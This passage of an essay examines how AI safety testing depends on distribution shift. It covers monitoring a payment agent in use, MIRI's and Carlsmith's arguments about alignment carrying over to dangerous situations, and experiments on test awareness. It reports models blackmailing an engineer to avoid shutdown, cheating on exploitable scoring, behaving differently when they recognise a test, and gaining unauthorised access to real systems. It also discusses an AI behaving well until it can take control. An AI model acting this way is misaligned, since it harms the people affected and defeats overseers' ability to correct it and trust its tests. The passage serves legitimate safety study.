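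A general-purpose model has no comparable domain, because its users choose the task. Developers publish rules that forbid some uses, but they allow all others, whether or not anyone has tested them. It is also hard to write a boundary that software can check. A car's sensors can detect snow, but software may not be able to tell from a request for "help with this form" whether the form is for a library card or an asylum claim.

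The same difficulty arises under the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions set out in the provider's documents. Providers must test high-risk systems using measures and thresholds that suit this purpose. However, the Act defines general-purpose models partly by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a provider can describe that ability truthfully without identifying any population of inputs to test.

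The Act partly deals with this through rules for the finished application. A company that makes a general-purpose system high-risk by giving it a new purpose takes on the duties of a provider. That seems sensible, because the company knows more than the model's developer about what its users will ask. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, whatever the models' purpose.

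Even a precise purpose doesn't determine how often each kind of input will appear. "Approving supplier payments for small building firms" rules out most of what people send to chatbots, but the company still has to estimate, or observe in use, how many invoices will be handwritten and how many will be fraudulent.

### Monitoring in use

Once customers start using the agent, the developer can sample directly from the right population, which is the requests customers actually make. NIST has noted a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world settings. If the developer picks 3,000 of each day's ten million requests at random and finds no failures, the upper bound on that day's failure rate is 0.1 percent. That bound accounts for handwritten invoices in their true proportion, even if the developer never thought of them.

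The payments to check have to be chosen at random. Customers' complaints help find problems, but they give a poor estimate of the failure rate because most people don't notice a well-disguised fraud. Checking a payment properly may require a phone call to the supplier, which makes 3,000 checks a day expensive.

A 95 percent bound can be wrong one time in 20, so a developer who calculates a new one each day should expect some to be wrong over a year. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* studies "anytime-valid" methods, which keep the chance that any of the bounds is wrong below 5 percent, however often the developer calculates a new one. These methods need somewhat more data to reach the same bound.

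Even perfect monitoring covers only requests that the agent has already handled. If the agent failed on every handwritten invoice, about 15 of the first day's 3,000 checks would show it, and the chance that none would is less than one in a million. But by the end of that day, the agent would have made 50,000 mistakes. The developer could cut the first day's mistakes to about 500 by starting with 1 percent of the traffic. The first customers would have to be chosen at random, because volunteers might send no handwritten invoices.

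## Whether trained good behaviour carries over to new situations

Checking a random sample of real requests works for a payment agent because the company can afford the losses from the agent's first mistakes. Some researchers worry that more powerful systems could do irreversible harm, such as taking control away from their overseers. Monitoring would detect that failure too late. Developers of such systems therefore have to rely on good behaviour in harmless situations carrying over to dangerous ones. This safety argument depends more heavily than any other on the idea of distribution shift.

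### From safe situations to dangerous ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave a well-known version of the argument in 2022, and MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a later edition of it. A system is aligned, roughly, if it pursues what its developers intended. Yudkowsky argues that developers can't teach alignment by letting a powerful system do lethal things and then correcting it. They have to teach it while the system is too weak or too confined to do great harm, and hope that what it learned still holds in dangerous conditions.

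In the 2025 essay *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Carlsmith counts an input as dangerous if it gives the AI a real opportunity to go rogue and succeed. Developers can train and test only on safe inputs.

So far, the argument is true almost by definition. If developers never test on dangerous inputs, the test population and the dangerous population do not overlap. But the same is true of anything else developers leave out. Carlsmith imagines an AI that never talks to fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, during training. Its first conversation with one is also outside the training population, yet nobody expects the AI to start behaving bizarrely. The argument also needs the premise that moving from safe to dangerous situations tends to break good behaviour.

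MIRI gives several reasons why trained good behaviour may not carry over to new situations. A system may only consider replacing its operators once it expects to succeed, so earlier tests would not reveal whether it would try. A system that planned to replace them would also have a motive to behave well until then. Greater intelligence also brings new options and ways of thinking, which could undermine several safeguards at once.

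MIRI also argues that abilities carry over to new situations better than good goals do. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it can't correct goals that merely happen to match the developers' goals in every tested case, because they lead to no mistakes there. The main evidence is that natural selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people invented contraception and use it. This is a single case, and developers have much more control over how a model is trained than natural selection had over how humans evolved. MIRI expects this objection and thinks people who raise it give too little weight to the only known case in which such a process produced general intelligence.

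Carlsmith is less pessimistic, and points out that we can be confident a close friend would not kill us even if the friend has never had the chance. The essay divides the problem into four steps:

1. Get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, and evaluate accurately whether it does.
2. Make sure it isn't behaving well just to mislead its evaluators.
3. Make sure that nothing else about dangerous inputs stops it from following instructions.
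4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

Carlsmith considers the second step the hardest and the fourth comparatively easy. Only the third concerns generalisation in the usual sense. If an AI had been deceiving its evaluators and then went rogue, it would be doing what it had already planned, so this would not be a failure to generalise. The new situation would surprise only the developers, which fits Chollet's distinction between what is new to a system and what is new to its developer.

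### What makes a payment run new

Input (d), the request that an agent approve a real payment run, shows how much the argument depends on the reference population. The request is ordinary compared with the pretraining text, since people have written many emails about approving payments. It is new compared with the post-training tasks if the developer trained the model only on conversations, but familiar if the training included simulated accounts. It is also new compared with the situations in which the model has held real power if every earlier payment was simulated.

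The safety argument relies on the last of these populations, but real power affects the world only after the model has replied. If a simulated request and a real one are identical to the last character, including the account records and the agent's earlier steps, the same model run in the same way will approve both with the same probability, even though a mistake does more harm in the real case.

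Real power can therefore change the agent's behaviour only if the input also changes. The input might reveal that the money is real, or real payments might come with longer sessions, larger sums and people trying to cheat. The developer can list what changes when the money becomes real and check how the agent behaved in tests that included each change. This is more useful than asking whether the payment run is out of distribution.

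Danger is also a matter of degree for a payment agent. The company could let it send £50 without approval, then £500, then £5,000, and stop if something goes wrong. Carlsmith similarly argues that, for more powerful systems, success with one set of dangerous inputs is evidence about the next. But a failure on any new set may leave no chance to try again, and it is hard to think of a low-stakes version of disabling human oversight.

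### When shared features matter more than stakes

In reply to MIRI, the Dolphins example suggests that a new situation may share so much with familiar ones that higher stakes make little difference. Spaghetti monsters are too easy a test, because nothing tempts an AI to worship them, whereas power is useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith therefore adds a button that gives the AI more computing power and would help with most of its tasks. The developers train the AI never to press it. They leave fans of some other teams out of training, and check that the AI still doesn't press the button with those fans before it meets any Dolphins fans. If it passes this test and isn't deceiving anyone, there is little reason to expect it to act differently with Dolphins fans.

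Carlsmith accepts that the move to dangerous inputs may be unlike any change that developers can study safely. Goodman's "grue" shows why more safe tests can't establish by themselves whether good behaviour will carry over. "Follow instructions" and "follow instructions unless going rogue would succeed" produce the same behaviour on every safe input, just as "green" and "grue" both describe every emerald examined so far. "Never press the button, except when talking to a Dolphins fan" also fits all the tests. We dismiss this rule because we can't think of a reason training would produce it, but MIRI has offered reasons training might produce the rogue rule. The disagreement is therefore about what training tends to produce, and measuring how far dangerous inputs lie from the training data would not resolve it.

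*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a later essay in Carlsmith's series, compares alignment with image recognition. Image models make some mistakes that no human would, yet they can be reliable enough for practical use even outside their training distribution, and AIs with alien motives might be similar. The CLIP experiments only partly support this comparison, since CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on drawings when its training data contained none. The essay still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than people.

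### Training on the test and training on reasons

Experiments can at least show what carries over from one kind of safe situation to another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix a failure in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests where the models acted as agents with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

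Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tool use. Kutasov and colleagues think this was enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for models working as agents. They suggest that in agentic situations the training didn't cover, the model drew on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

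The researchers first trained the model on tens of thousands of dilemmas resembling the tests. They compared this with training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
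|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about test-like dilemmas. It also did better on a broader automated audit that neither kind of training had targeted, where training on test-like dilemmas brought no improvement. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on such dilemmas is risky because it removes the bad test results that would reveal a problem without removing much of the problem itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. It still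 misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, although the two models also differ in other ways.

Kutasov and colleagues call the advice data "out-of-distribution" relative to the tests. The format does differ, because in the advice data a person faces the dilemma and the model only talks, while in the tests the model faces the dilemma and can act. But the subject is similar, since both concern a reasonable goal that someone could reach by breaking rules or avoiding oversight. How far the model had to generalise depends on which description we use, as it did for the question about the fnurzle.

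Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped that step, the model misbehaved 19 percent of the time, almost as often as with no additional training. The users' dilemmas and the format were the same in both versions, so most of the benefit must have come from the quality of the answers. This supports the reply that shared features can matter more than a change of setting, at least when the shared feature is a way of reasoning.

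Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, training on both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In other runs, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in settings close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on aligned documents scored about the same as models trained on misaligned ones.

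The two companies' results need not conflict, because the companies used different documents, models and later training. Anthropic followed its documents with reinforcement learning on harmlessness, which could have strengthened the documents' effect, while OpenAI used reasoning tasks. OpenAI describes its results as early. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is also more cautious than *Teaching Claude Why*. It gives the research team's overall judgement, not a measured rate, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

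These experiments show that good behaviour can carry over from conversations to simulated emergencies. But all the situations were safe, so a model that behaved well only when it had no real power could have produced the same results. Kutasov and colleagues say that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose a catastrophic action.

### When a model can tell tests from real use

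A model can behave differently in tests and in real use only if its inputs differ. To measure how much they differ, mix equal numbers of test inputs and real ones, and let A be the share that the best possible guesser would sort correctly. The total variation distance between the two populations, which Zhao and colleagues used for their letter puzzles, is then 2A − 1. For a model that responds to each input in a fixed way, or with fixed probabilities,

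difference between failure rates in use and in tests ≤ 2A − 1

If nobody could tell test inputs from real requests better than chance (50 percent), the failure rates on the two would be equal. If the best possible guesser is right 60 percent of the time, the rates could differ by up to 20 percentage points, so a payment agent that fails on at most 0.1 percent of tests could fail on up to 20.1 percent of real requests. To guarantee a difference of no more than 0.1 points, the best guesser's accuracy would have to be no higher than 50.05 percent. Measuring even one guesser's accuracy that precisely would take about four million examples, and a better guesser might still exist.

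If a model can reliably tell tests from real use, the two populations must therefore differ. This is one of the few cases in which "a different distribution" has a definite meaning for a general-purpose model, because nobody has to choose a measure of similarity first. But the inequality only limits how much behaviour can differ between tests and real use, and doesn't show that it does differ. If every test used British spelling and every customer used American spelling, a guesser could be right every time, and the agent might still treat the two alike. The inequality also doesn't show in which direction behaviour would change. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might take risks because it treats the consequences as unreal.

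Anthropic measures whether a model recognises that it is being tested by examining its internal activity during audits. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or higher means that treating the situation as a test influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

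These figures alone don't show how well Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real use, because that also depends on how often it mistakes real use for a test. A guesser relying on the score would be right 70 percent of the time if 3 percent of real conversations scored as high, but only half the time if 43 percent did. The figures may also understate recognition, since they leave out cases in which the model noticed the test and acted no differently. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognition changes behaviour, or in which direction.

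A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Claude models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line reduced cheating from 34 to 7 percent for Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. peralice calls the findings very tentative. The experiment covered only one environment, chosen because the same line had made the most revealing difference there in earlier work, and it did not measure whether Fable 5.2 could recognise a test without being told.

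peralice then gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, and the model cheated there too. Its average rate across a set of environments built to tempt models was only about 10 percent. A low rate in tests designed to look tempting may therefore say little about tasks that contain a loophole by accident.

Some developers try to train models to behave the same whether or not they think they are being tested. Claude's constitution asks this of Claude, and also asks it to act as if the consequences may be real. If this worked, a model could recognise every test without making the results misleading. But this consistency is also a trained behaviour, so developers have to find out whether it carries over to real use.

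Models can also be wrong about where a test ends, so their mistakes during a test can cause harm outside it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models could reach the internet because another company had misconfigured a test environment. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

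Anthropic partly blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Its earlier reports had already described both tendencies, so tests had given some warning of what the models did on real systems. The incidents still changed the company's overall judgement, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The models involved were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often customers would see similar behaviour.

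### Tests built from real requests

A developer can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real traffic. For the payment agent, the developer could record a random sample of customers' requests, with their permission, and give these to a new version of the agent that has no access to real accounts. The first message in each test would then come from the deployment distribution, so only clues such as an old date could distinguish it from a live request.

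The later steps are harder to imitate. Once the agent looks up an invoice or questions a supplier, the developer has to simulate the reply. If each simulated reply has a 2 percent chance of revealing that it is part of a test, a test with 50 replies has a 64 percent chance of doing so. In recorded conversations, customers were answering the old agent, so their answers may not fit what the new one says. The developer can avoid most of these problems by running the new agent on live requests and having ordinary software hold every payment until a person has checked it. The agent then gets real inputs, as long as none of them reveal the hold, and its mistakes do no harm.

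That works because the company can intercept a payment. It would not work for an action that does harm before anyone can check it, such as persuading the person who does the checking. Real traffic also contains only situations that have already occurred. A record of ten million supplier payments includes no case in which the agent could have taken over the company's accounts unnoticed, so the developer would have to invent one.

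Carlsmith calls such an invention a "fake rogue option" and doubts that developers can rely on it, because a model smarter than its testers may see through the pretence. Developers might one day get around this by using interpretability tools to change what the model believes about its situation. Without such tools, they can't fake some situations. One of Carlsmith's examples is showing the model the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. Nobody had factored it when Carlsmith wrote, and a model could detect false factors by multiplying them. If a model behaved well only until it saw the correct factors, its developers couldn't build a test that would reveal this.
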